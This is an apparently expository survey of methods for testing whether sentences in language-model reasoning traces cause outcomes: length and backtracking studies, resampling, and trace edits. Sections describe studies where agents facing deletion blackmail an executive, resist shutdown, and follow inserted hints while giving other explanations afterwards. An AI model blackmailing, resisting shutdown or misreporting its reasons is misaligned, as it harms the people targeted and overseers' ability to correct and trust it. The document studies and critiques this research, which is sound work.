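Among answers to the same question, those with shorter reasoning traces can be much more accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 answers per question with each of four large models, excluded any cut off by the token limit, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. On competition maths, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model was right in 63.4% of its shortest answers, 47.7% of random ones and 28.9% of its longest. For the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%. On science questions, that model's shortest answers did no better than random ones.

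Hassid and colleagues also split the questions into thirds by how often the model solved them. Models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on hard questions as on easy ones, but within each third of the maths questions, right answers were shorter than wrong ones. Longer answers therefore go with failure both between questions and within them, possibly for quite different reasons. On the hardest third of the science questions, however, three of the four models wrote slightly more when they were right, and the fourth wrote the same amount.

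Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as answers get longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models, which answered each maths question ten times. The best accuracy came from anywhere between the shortest and the fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and the dataset. Across all answers to the harder of the two datasets, the correlations between length and accuracy were −0.68 and −0.72 for the two models. The 8,000-token limit may explain part of this, because an answer that reaches the limit usually stops before giving a result. Wrong answers on that dataset averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off.

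*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that length matters mainly on questions of medium difficulty. It compared each answer's length with the average length of the correct answers to the same question. On questions that Qwen3 models solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and fell on both sides. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Part of the peak may be an artefact, because each correct answer is included in the average it is compared with. Correct answers will therefore tend to be near the average, especially when there are only a few.

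He and colleagues also changed length directly by rewarding short answers in training. A small Qwen3 model became more accurate on many questions it had previously solved 25 to 50% of the time, as the within-question pattern would suggest. With the same reward, a larger model's answers first got shorter and then longer, mainly because its wrong answers grew. Training changes much more than length, so neither result isolates the effect of a longer trace.

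Researchers who have only one trace per question sometimes use its length to measure the question's difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with a small model trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, as the number of steps a standard search algorithm needs to solve it. Trace length tracked difficulty on mazes like those in training, but not on some unfamiliar kinds. On 100 grids without walls, the model found a valid path in only 5, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it ran out of space. Length may track difficulty more reliably in large reasoning models, but adjusting for it is a poor substitute for comparing traces on the same question.

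### Backtracking at matched length

Longer traces have more room for backtracking, so Hassid and colleagues also compared right and wrong traces of similar length. They counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". On maths problems, wrong traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model contained 352 of these words on average and right ones 95. Among traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, the averages were 279 and 171, so the difference remained but was less than half as large.

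The largest DeepSeek-R1 model was the exception. Overall, its wrong maths traces contained more backtracking words than its right ones (323 against 188), but at matched length the right traces contained more in six of the seven length groups. Most of the overall difference arose because the wrong traces were longer.

Traces of similar length can still come from questions of different difficulty. A 12,000-token trace might be a direct solution to a hard problem or repeated attempts at an easy one, and these differ in more than how much they backtrack. Backtracking also lengthens a trace, since each abandoned attempt adds tokens. If it harms accuracy partly by using up space, comparing traces of the same length leaves out that harm. Matching on length can also create a false association by pairing traces that reached the same length for different reasons.

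In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) analysed backtracking in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. Moderate backtracks tended to start earlier in correct traces, at about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 in incorrect ones on the 2024 problems. Incorrect traces had more than twice as many clusters of backtracks, and the difference persisted to the end of the trace. The researchers conclude that an isolated early correction is often compatible with success, and that repeated late corrections are a warning sign.

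Their main comparisons pool traces from all the problems, although 100 traces per problem is enough to compare traces within each problem. On the 2024 problems, the median correct trace was about 5,800 words long and the median incorrect one about 14,900. A first backtrack at 2,000 words could just mean that the problem was easy and everything happened sooner. The late clusters are harder to explain this way, because they also appear when the researchers measure position as a fraction of the trace. Even so, hard problems could cause both late clusters and wrong answers without either causing the other.

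### What the question leaves behind

Su and colleagues say that comparing several answers to one question holds all other factors constant. It does hold the question constant, but the reasoning can go well in one trace and badly in another. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on a single question, and in half of them it gets stuck before "Wait" has a chance to appear:

| State of the reasoning | Traces with "Wait" | Right | Traces without "Wait" | Right | Difference |
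|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 40 | 30% | 10 | 20% | +10 points |
| Not stuck | 10 | 90% | 40 | 80% | +10 points |
| All | 50 | 42% | 50 | 68% | −26 points |

"Wait" adds 10 points in each state, but traces with it score 26 points lower overall. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the state of the reasoning in place of difficulty. Question fixed effects can't help, because there is only one question and subtracting its average from every trace leaves the difference at −26. Collecting more data, even ten thousand traces, would only narrow the margin of error around the same misleading number.

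There is good reason to think that real traces behave like this. Kou and colleagues' planted-error experiments showed that a mistake makes "wait" more likely. *ReflCtrl* (2025) looked at about 50,000 pairs of consecutive steps and found significantly higher entropy in steps just before a reflection, meaning that the model was less certain which token to write next. A less certain model is presumably more likely to end up wrong.

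One way to account for difficulty is to compare traces in which the model was similarly uncertain. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro split their maths traces by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. In the more certain 80%, traces with a change of strategy were correct 22.9 percentage points less often than traces without one. In the least certain 20%, the gap was 7.4 points, and they could not distinguish it from zero when they compared traces on the same problem. This fits the idea that much of the penalty for a shift comes from uncertainty that was already there. But they averaged entropy over the whole trace, including everything after the shift. If changing strategy makes the later text more or less certain, the split is partly a result of the shift. A measure of whether the model was already stuck has to use only the text before the shift.

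Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired short traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. In ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. In the matched pairs, the correlation was about zero. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace in a pair was right only half a percentage point less often than the shorter one.

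Some of the fall from −0.252 may come from fixing the question, since the traces in each pair share a question as well as a plan. Hassid and colleagues and Feng and colleagues had already fixed the question, though, and for most models they still found that shorter traces did better. Fixing the plan too nearly removes the difference, which suggests that short traces do better mostly because they follow a better plan. The studies used different models and questions, so this comparison isn't a clean test.

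The same-plan result is narrower than the effect of length in general. If extra length makes a model abandon its plan for a worse one, Wang and Reid's pairs exclude that trace, so their estimate misses the harm. Their figure is closest to a direct effect, the change in accuracy from writing more while following the same plan. This effect wasn't zero for every model, as some DeepSeek distilled models gained about 2 points from the longer trace. A labeller who couldn't see which trace was right examined the extra text. Checking was more common when the longer trace was the correct one, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

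No list of matched properties can be complete. A researcher might match on the question, the temperature, the plan and the uncertainty, and still miss an arithmetic slip three lines before the word "Wait". Comparing continuations of an identical prefix is the sure way to match on everything. Ordinary collections of traces contain few such comparisons, because separately written traces almost never share more than their opening words.

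### Picking the best of 64 traces

Feng and colleagues try another way to get from correlation to causation. For each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and each GPQA-Diamond question, they sampled 64 traces and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over picking a trace at random. Choosing by length or review ratio also helped most models, though less. They call the results "causal evidence for all metrics" because they intervened on the rule for selecting an answer.

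The 100 traces in the last table show why this doesn't follow. A random trace is right 55% of the time, but a random trace without "Wait" is right 68% of the time, so the word would look harmful in the selection test. If an experimenter prevents the model from writing "Wait", half the traces still get stuck and are right 20% of the time. The other half are right 80% of the time, so overall accuracy falls from 55% to 50%.

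The two calculations use the same success rates with different weights:

selecting: P(right | no "Wait") = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%

preventing: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

Only 20% of the traces without "Wait" are stuck, so choosing among them mostly avoids the stuck ones. Preventing the model from writing "Wait" leaves just as many traces stuck and removes something that helped them. Selection uses the feature to predict which traces are right without changing any of them, so any feature that predicts success will pass the test. For example, if traces containing "this matches my earlier result" are usually right, choosing them will raise accuracy, but we wouldn't expect pasting that sentence into a bad trace to improve it.

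Feng and colleagues selected the trace with the least reviewing for nine models and the trace with the most for Claude 3.7, in each case following the correlation they had already found. A gain from selecting this way confirms that the correlation holds on new problems, but it gives no further reason to think that reviewing helps Claude 3.7 and harms the others.

When they repeated the test on 180 harder maths questions, choosing Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least reviewing, gave an accuracy of 0. They suspect that these questions were in Qwen's training data. It is likelier that the shortest of 64 traces is unusual, perhaps because the model skipped the reasoning altogether, than that brevity makes Qwen fail every one of these questions while helping it on the AIME, as we would have to conclude if selection revealed causes.

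Selection can still be useful. The experiment establishes that a system that picks answers by failed-step fraction will be right more often than one that picks at random, which is a causal claim about the system. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's length limit works similarly. On the 2024 AIME problems, discarding the 29.9% of traces that ran over 12,000 words raised accuracy among the remaining ones from 73.2% to 80.6%. But Feng and colleagues want to make a claim about the reasoning itself, that a trace would have been more likely to succeed if it had contained fewer failed steps.

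Selection can also confound an experiment that changes the model. For each of 1,000 questions, Hassid and colleagues took ten traces and trained models on either the shortest, the longest or a random one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on competition maths, compared with 56.3% for random traces, while a 7-billion-parameter model showed no gain. Judging by their earlier results, the shortest traces were probably also the most often correct, so the larger model may have improved because it learned from better solutions, whatever their length.

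Testing the claim about failed steps requires altering a trace and letting the model continue from it, as Feng and colleagues also did by deleting failed branches.

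## Resampling the trace from a chosen point

To resample a trace, an experimenter returns the model to the point where it wrote a sentence and lets it continue from there as many times as the budget allows.

### The procedure

The sentences of a trace are numbered S₁, S₂ and so on. The claim might be about a sentence Sᵢ such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

1. Fix the prompt and all the sentences before Sᵢ.
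2. Let the model continue from there 100 times, each time to the end of its answer or action. Each continuation opens with a new sentence, Tᵢ, which may or may not resemble Sᵢ.
3. Put Sᵢ back and generate another 100 continuations that start after it.
4. Label the outcome of every run.
5. In the first batch, keep the runs in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. Compare their outcomes with those of the second batch.

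Analysing a whole trace requires only one batch of runs per sentence, because the runs that start after Sᵢ are also the replacement runs for Sᵢ₊₁.

In a drug trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. Here the model's own sampling replaces the coin toss. Both batches have the same prompt, difficulty, earlier mistakes and starting internal state. In the earlier example of a model that gets stuck, resampling from a stuck prefix would give the correct comparison, 30% after "Wait" and 20% after anything else.

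Discarding some runs in step 5 doesn't undo the randomisation. The replacement sentence is drawn at random, so filtering on it only changes what Sᵢ is compared with. The result is the total effect of Sᵢ at that point.

Sentences that look alike can have very different effects. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a geometry solution in which the model twice writes that there may be an error. The first time, it questions the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer stays the same. The second time, it questions the coordinates of one point and finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone, the best score was about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

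### Forced answers and free continuations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance. For forced-answer importance, they stopped the trace after each sentence, added words that begin the final answer, and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's score is the difference between the answers sampled just before it and those sampled just after it. Calculations scored highest on this measure.

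Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning doesn't capture the effect of a plan it hasn't carried out yet. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rises sharply at that sentence when the model continues freely, but forcing an answer there doesn't reveal the increase.

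Counterfactual importance uses free continuations:

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(answer | Tᵢ replaces Sᵢ, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, which here requires their embeddings to have a similarity below 0.8, the median in the data. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log[ P(a) / Q(a) ]

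The sum runs over all possible answers a, and D is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one right and one wrong trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences each, and ignored everything after the model had effectively settled on an answer. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. A smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern on the same ten problems.

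When the researchers resampled a sentence expressing uncertainty, the model usually wrote another one of the same kind. Much of the comparison behind the high score for uncertainty is therefore between one doubt and another, such as doubting a formula and doubting the arithmetic. The score suggests that it matters which doubt the model raises, but it is much weaker evidence about whether having doubts matters at all. The score for plans is a little easier to interpret, because the model more often replaced them with other kinds of sentence.

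The same runs can also show how one sentence affects later ones. In a problem about counting printed digits, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made one later "Wait" 22 percentage points less likely. The model's final answer in that trace was still wrong.

### The size and direction of an effect

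A divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely. Raising the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.020, and so does lowering it to 40%. Changes among wrong answers also count. If a sentence leaves accuracy at 50% but changes the probabilities of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the divergence is 0.42.

For these reasons Du and colleagues prefer the signed difference that Macar and colleagues used for résumé screening, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. It compares the probability of the outcome after Sᵢ with the average over everything the model might write next, including Sᵢ itself or a paraphrase. If the model writes something equivalent to Sᵢ in a share q of its continuations, and the wording makes no difference, then

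advantage = (1 − q) × [ P(outcome | Sᵢ) − P(outcome | something different) ]

A sentence that changes the outcome by 40 points, but that the model would write 90% of the time anyway, has an advantage of only 4 points. A calculation can be essential to the answer and still have an advantage of zero if the model does it every time. Du and colleagues consider zero the right score for such a step, since it adds nothing to what the prefix already made likely. That is reasonable for finding turning points, but the score doesn't show whether the model would reach the same answer without the step.

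Counterfactual importance does address that question because it discards the paraphrases, but this may leave few runs. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. Calculations were among the sentences the model most often repeated in similar words, so their scores are probably among the least certain.

Most sentences have a small advantage because a trace contains so many of them, and their advantages add up to the total change in the probability of the outcome. If a trace of 150 sentences starts with a 50% chance of its eventual answer and ends at 100%, the average advantage is a third of a percentage point. Du and colleagues found that only 1.8% of steps changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 points in a small Qwen3 model with its extended reasoning switched off. The share was even lower with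 extended reasoning on. We should therefore expect a near-zero average for one kind of sentence, and it means little until we compare it with the averages for other kinds.

Small effects can also accumulate. When that model reached a wrong answer with extended reasoning on, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases and mostly in a single step in 24%.

### Ideas that return after removal

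Suppose a model writes "the affair gives me leverage", and resampling replaces this sentence with a remark about the stock price. The model may still bring up the leverage three sentences later. The runs with and without the original sentence will then end in much the same way, even if the idea is crucial to the blackmail. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its experiments with editing single steps of a trace were uninformative, which the paper attributes to the model recovering the right answer from the remaining steps.

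Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience. They resample from Sᵢ and search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to Sᵢ. If that sentence is similar enough, they resample again from where it appears. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea comes back, up to a fixed maximum. An early sentence has more text after it in which the idea can return, so scores aren't strictly comparable between categories of sentence that tend to occur at different points.

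Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, requires the idea to stay away:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D[ p(outcome | no Tⱼ ≈ Sᵢ for any j ≥ i) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ) ]

The only change from counterfactual importance is the condition, which now covers every sentence from position i onwards.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the scenario in which an email agent learns that the company will wipe it at 5pm. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

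Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Plan-making sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email, scored higher on both measures. The categories had scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces barely changed the rate of blackmail, whether the sentences were handwritten or produced by the model at that point.

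A divergence of 0.001 limits the average change in the blackmail rate to about 2 percentage points, and 0.003 limits it to about 4. These limits follow from a standard inequality between divergences and differences in probability. Divergences this small are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Taken at face value, both limits are below the 5-point effect in the earlier claim, although that claim specified a neutral remark as the contrast.

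Some features of the design would make small effects more likely. Every trace ended in blackmail, so the model may already have been almost certain to blackmail by the time a survival sentence appeared, and the sentence could then raise the rate only slightly. The condition in the formula also applies only from position i onwards. If the model wrote "Must prevent wipe at all costs" in sentence 5, that sentence stays in the prefix when the researchers resample a similar sentence at position 20. The repetition could then score near zero even if the first statement mattered. A stricter test would use only the first survival sentence in each trace, and only when it comes before any plan.

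Macar and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that self-preservation sentences "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail", but they are more careful in their discussion. There they call the result a null finding and say that it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, because their methods examine only text. They also note that their experiments mostly concern specific prompts. The cautious version is better supported. The study gives fairly good evidence that individual survival sentences, at the places where these models wrote them, did little to change what happened next.

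### Selecting runs by what happens later

Counterfactual++ importance keeps only the runs in which an idea never returns. This selection can undo the randomisation, just as looking only at rollouts with a recheck can. Ordinary counterfactual importance avoids this problem.

Suppose survival talk has no effect on whether the model blackmails. After a certain prefix, half the continuations deal with the inbox, and 10% of those end in blackmail. The other half dwell on the wipe, and 90% of those end in blackmail. Survival talk comes up later in 20% of the inbox runs and 80% of the wipe runs.

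| Continuation | Runs | Runs without survival talk | Blackmail among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with the inbox | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Dwells on the wipe | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 13 |

The runs that pass the filter end in blackmail 26% of the time, compared with 50% for runs that keep the original sentence. The sentence therefore appears to raise the blackmail rate by 24 percentage points, even though it has no effect on it.

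A better method is to delete each survival sentence as soon as the model writes it, keep everything before it and resample until the model writes something else. No run drops out, so the wipe runs remain half of the sample and the rate correctly stays at 50%. The resilience procedure works much like this. However, the formula for counterfactual++ importance describes a filter on finished traces, and Macar and colleagues describe using the resilience analysis to identify the runs that pass it. The severity of the bias depends on how many runs they redrew and how many they discarded.

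The bias would affect plans most. A model that is going to blackmail someone will usually write a plan first. If the researchers discard every run in which a similar plan appears, they will also discard most of the runs that end in blackmail, and plans will score highly even if writing them down has no effect. Survival sentences seldom reappear, so the filter removes fewer of their runs. The filter could therefore account for part of the gap between the two categories, and it may help explain why the gap appeared only when the researchers switched to the new measure.

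The low score for survival talk is more reliable. Survival talk and blackmail probably share causes, such as attention to the wipe, and if so, the filter would make the sentences look more influential than they are. The bias could hide a real effect only if it ran in the opposite direction and happened to be about the same size as the effect.

### Other differences between the sentences

Resampling randomises whole sentences, while most claims are about a single feature. "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" mentions survival, but it also dismisses ethics. If the model instead writes "Kyle is the only one who can stop this", the new sentence does neither and also introduces a person to put pressure on. Resampling can show that one sentence leads to more blackmail than the other, but not which difference is responsible.

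Collecting many sentences with the same feature helps because their other properties vary. In the résumé study, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the change in the "yes" rate within each cluster. A single resample gives almost no information about one sentence, but the average over a cluster can be fairly precise. Each comparison still uses two points in the same trace, so pooling the traces doesn't bring back the problem of differing prefixes.

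Even then, a sentence's effect depends on what else the model might have written. Macar and colleagues list remarks about overqualification among the strongest pushes towards a "no", and on one résumé "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the "yes" rate by 2.7 percentage points. But on four other résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Perhaps the model would usually have written a firmer objection at those points, so the tentative "maybe" helped the candidate by comparison. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had the strongest and most consistent effect, raising the rate by up to 7.5 points.

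Resampling can't separate properties that always occur together in the model's own sentences, however many sentences the researchers collect. If every sentence about survival also mentions the deadline, the researchers would have to write a sentence that mentions only one of them, and the model might never have written that sentence at that point.

### States that the model never writes down

Resampling removes confounding by giving every run the same prompt and prefix. This also prevents it from measuring the effect of anything the prompt and prefix already produce. If reading about the wipe creates an internal state that favours blackmail, that state is present in runs both with and without a survival sentence. The study would find no difference between the two groups even if the state caused all the blackmail.

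*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* gives some evidence that such a state can matter. In the same kind of scenario, Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. The author used 20 pairs of sentences to build a "desperate versus calm" direction in the model's activations. Pushing the activations towards calm lowered the rate to 13%, and all the output stayed coherent. Pushing them towards desperation raised it to 80%, but each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so that rise could easily be chance.

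The drop to 13% is too large to dismiss as chance, but there was no random push of the same strength to compare it with. At double the strength, the calm direction eliminated blackmail while 73% of outputs stayed coherent, whereas four random directions made the model produce gibberish. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation. The author is only about 50% confident that emotion is what matters. The experiment shows that changing a model's internal state can have a large effect on blackmail in a scenario where survival sentences seem to have very little. Steering can also change what the model writes, so the experiment doesn't show that the state works independently of the text.

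Macar and colleagues argue that their result still counts against self-preservation as a motive. They say that in a complicated situation, a model often has to write down its goals and conclusions to reason with them, so an important goal should appear in the text and have an effect there. This is persuasive for something like a plan with several steps, but less so for a simple preference against being wiped, which the model could recompute from the emails whenever it needed to.

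An experimenter can test for the motive by changing the situation instead of the trace. *SurvAIval* (2026) gives AI agents the same decision in pairs of scenarios that differ only in who bears the cost. If agents are protecting themselves, they should resist more when the cost falls on them, and in two of the pairs they did. In other pairs, a cost to other people also increased resistance, and agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Some of what looks like self-preservation may therefore be a more general reluctance to let things be shut down or harmed.

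### Cost

Generating 100 continuations at each sentence of a 100-sentence trace requires 10,000 continuations. At the same rate, the 20 maths traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied would require nearly 290,000. Macar and colleagues call the computation required the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. They suggest concentrating the continuations on the most informative positions. To test a claim about survival talk, a researcher could resample only where survival talk occurs and at a set of comparison points.

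Other methods avoid generating new text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how much less likely the rest of the existing trace becomes. This takes roughly one pass through the model per sentence. It shows how strongly the text the model wrote depends on each sentence, but not what the model would have written instead or whether it would have reached the same outcome through different reasoning.

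Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to a sentence and measuring the change in its predictions for each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the attention analysis on two 32-billion-parameter models and compared the results with labelled links between reasoning steps. The method was no better at finding those links than choosing the nearest preceding steps. Attention-blocking scores take less computation than resampling and may help researchers decide where to resample, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a sentence changed the outcome.

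## Editing the trace by inserting, deleting or corrupting text

Resampling can only compare sentences the model itself writes. To see what happens after a sentence it would never write, or after a calculation with one number changed, an experimenter has to edit the trace and let the model continue.

### Four edits and what each one tests

Most of the edits researchers use today go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces were short, averaging four sentences.

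| Edit | Procedure | Possibility it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace after a sentence and ask for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote the rest |
| Added mistake | Put an error into one sentence and let the model write the rest | The model ignores what the trace says |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | The wording carries information that a human reader can't see |
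| Filler | Replace the trace with rows of dots | Extra tokens help by allowing more computation, whatever they say |

The effect of truncating the trace depended heavily on the task. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Adding mistakes to the trace produced nearly the same ranking of tasks. Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, and filler never improved it.

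A trace can change many answers without making the model more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but truncating the trace changed the answer more often than on any other set except algebra. The trace must have turned right answers into wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse. Studies that report only accuracy can therefore underestimate how much the removed text affected the answers. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of each trace cut token use by 26.8% and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, although accuracy that high limits how many could have done so.

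The filler result also has a narrow scope. Wang and Reid cite later work in which meaningless filler did help on algorithmic tasks, but only after models were closely supervised in using it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) instead replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This edit removes the extra computation along with the content, so it tests whether the trace matters at all.

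### Inserting a reason to leave out Einstein

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested insertion with a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with one item that models almost always include. They then inserted a hint into the trace giving a reason to leave that item out. In the extreme version, the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. In the plausible version, it should avoid him because pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name. They ran each request on three models, 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 runs. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out.

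| Model | Item included, no hint | Item included, extreme hint | Item included, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The effect on the lists is far too large to attribute to chance or to the disruption that any edit causes. The part of the hint responsible is less clear, because each hint combines an instruction with a reason. Qwen3-235B followed both versions about equally, which suggests that the instruction caused most of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme version more often, but that version is also more forceful, with "must" and "NO Einstein" where the plausible one has "should". To test whether the reason matters, an experimenter would have to compare these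 hints with "I should avoid Einstein" alone.

When asked about the omission, the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The criterion for an acknowledgement was strict, so Hao and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The denominator is also unclear, because they describe asking the question when the item was missing but report asking it after all 30,000 runs with a hint. If they did ask every time, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's runs with a plausible hint contained no omission to explain, and its acknowledgement rate among real omissions could be as high as 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme hints only to about 7%, so the finding of a low rate for those hints holds either way. That finding concerns explanations given afterwards, since the reason appeared openly in the trace itself.

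Insertion shows that a sentence is sufficient to change an outcome, but it doesn't show that the sentence matters in ordinary runs. That also depends on how often the model writes it:

contribution to ordinary behaviour = P(model writes the sentence) × effect of the sentence

Suppose inserting a hint makes the model include Einstein 92 percentage points less often, but the model would write a similar sentence itself in only one trace out of 10,000. Such sentences would then change how often it includes Einstein in unedited traces by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Similarly, inserting "I will send the threat now" might make nearly every run end in blackmail without explaining why unedited runs do.

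### Edits that models recover from

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that reasoning models usually reach the right answer despite a small edit to the trace. They took correct traces from nine models and edited them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. Each model then continued its own edited trace eight times. On 600 maths problems, most models got a majority of the eight continuations right for nearly every problem.

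Repeated errors had little effect on the stronger models' accuracy. On logic problems, QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one inserted wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from 63.4% accuracy to 45.6%.

These results change how we should read the added-mistake test, because a model whose answer stays the same may have ignored the mistake or may have noticed and corrected it. A changed answer still shows that the model was using the trace. The models expressed much more doubt just after most of the edits, and they often wrote "Wait" and returned to the problem. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by more than 50% in every model, so it greatly affected the reasoning even where it didn't change the answer.

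Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote after it. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing suppresses the doubts models need to correct themselves.

That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. A paraphrase replaced everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed a single step, so the amount of edited text could explain the difference. Some paraphrases also changed the content. A model judge rated 7% of the sampled maths paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones as not equivalent to the originals. Lanham and colleagues saw almost no loss from paraphrasing, but their four-sentence traces probably contained little self-correction to suppress.

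Adding "Wait" after each edit gave a more direct test of doubt. On logic problems, when the edit came 10% of the way through, "Wait" raised the share of problems with a majority of right answers by 20.5 points after the unrelated opening, 3.0 points after a paraphrase and 1.1 points after a false fact. When the paraphrase came 90% of the way through, the gain was only 0.2 points. The word therefore helps a great deal when the edit has taken the model off the subject and much less when the model would probably have recovered anyway, a difference that an average over all positions and edits would hide.

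### Steps whose content appears elsewhere

Suppose a trace contains the calculation 17 × 4 = 68 and, later, the sentence "so there are 68 chairs". The model gets the right answer 90% of the time if at least one of the two is present, and 30% if both are missing. An experimenter who deletes one at a time will see no change in accuracy and give both a score of zero, even though deleting them together lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points.

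One solution is to delete steps one after another, as *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* does with correct maths traces. A step stays deleted only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text is still fairly probable. When measurements of the model's internals determined the order of removal, 18 to 31% of the steps survived on average, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 22 to 33% for a random order. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and ranked the steps by importance, 31 to 43% survived, so a strong model's reading was a worse guide than a random order.

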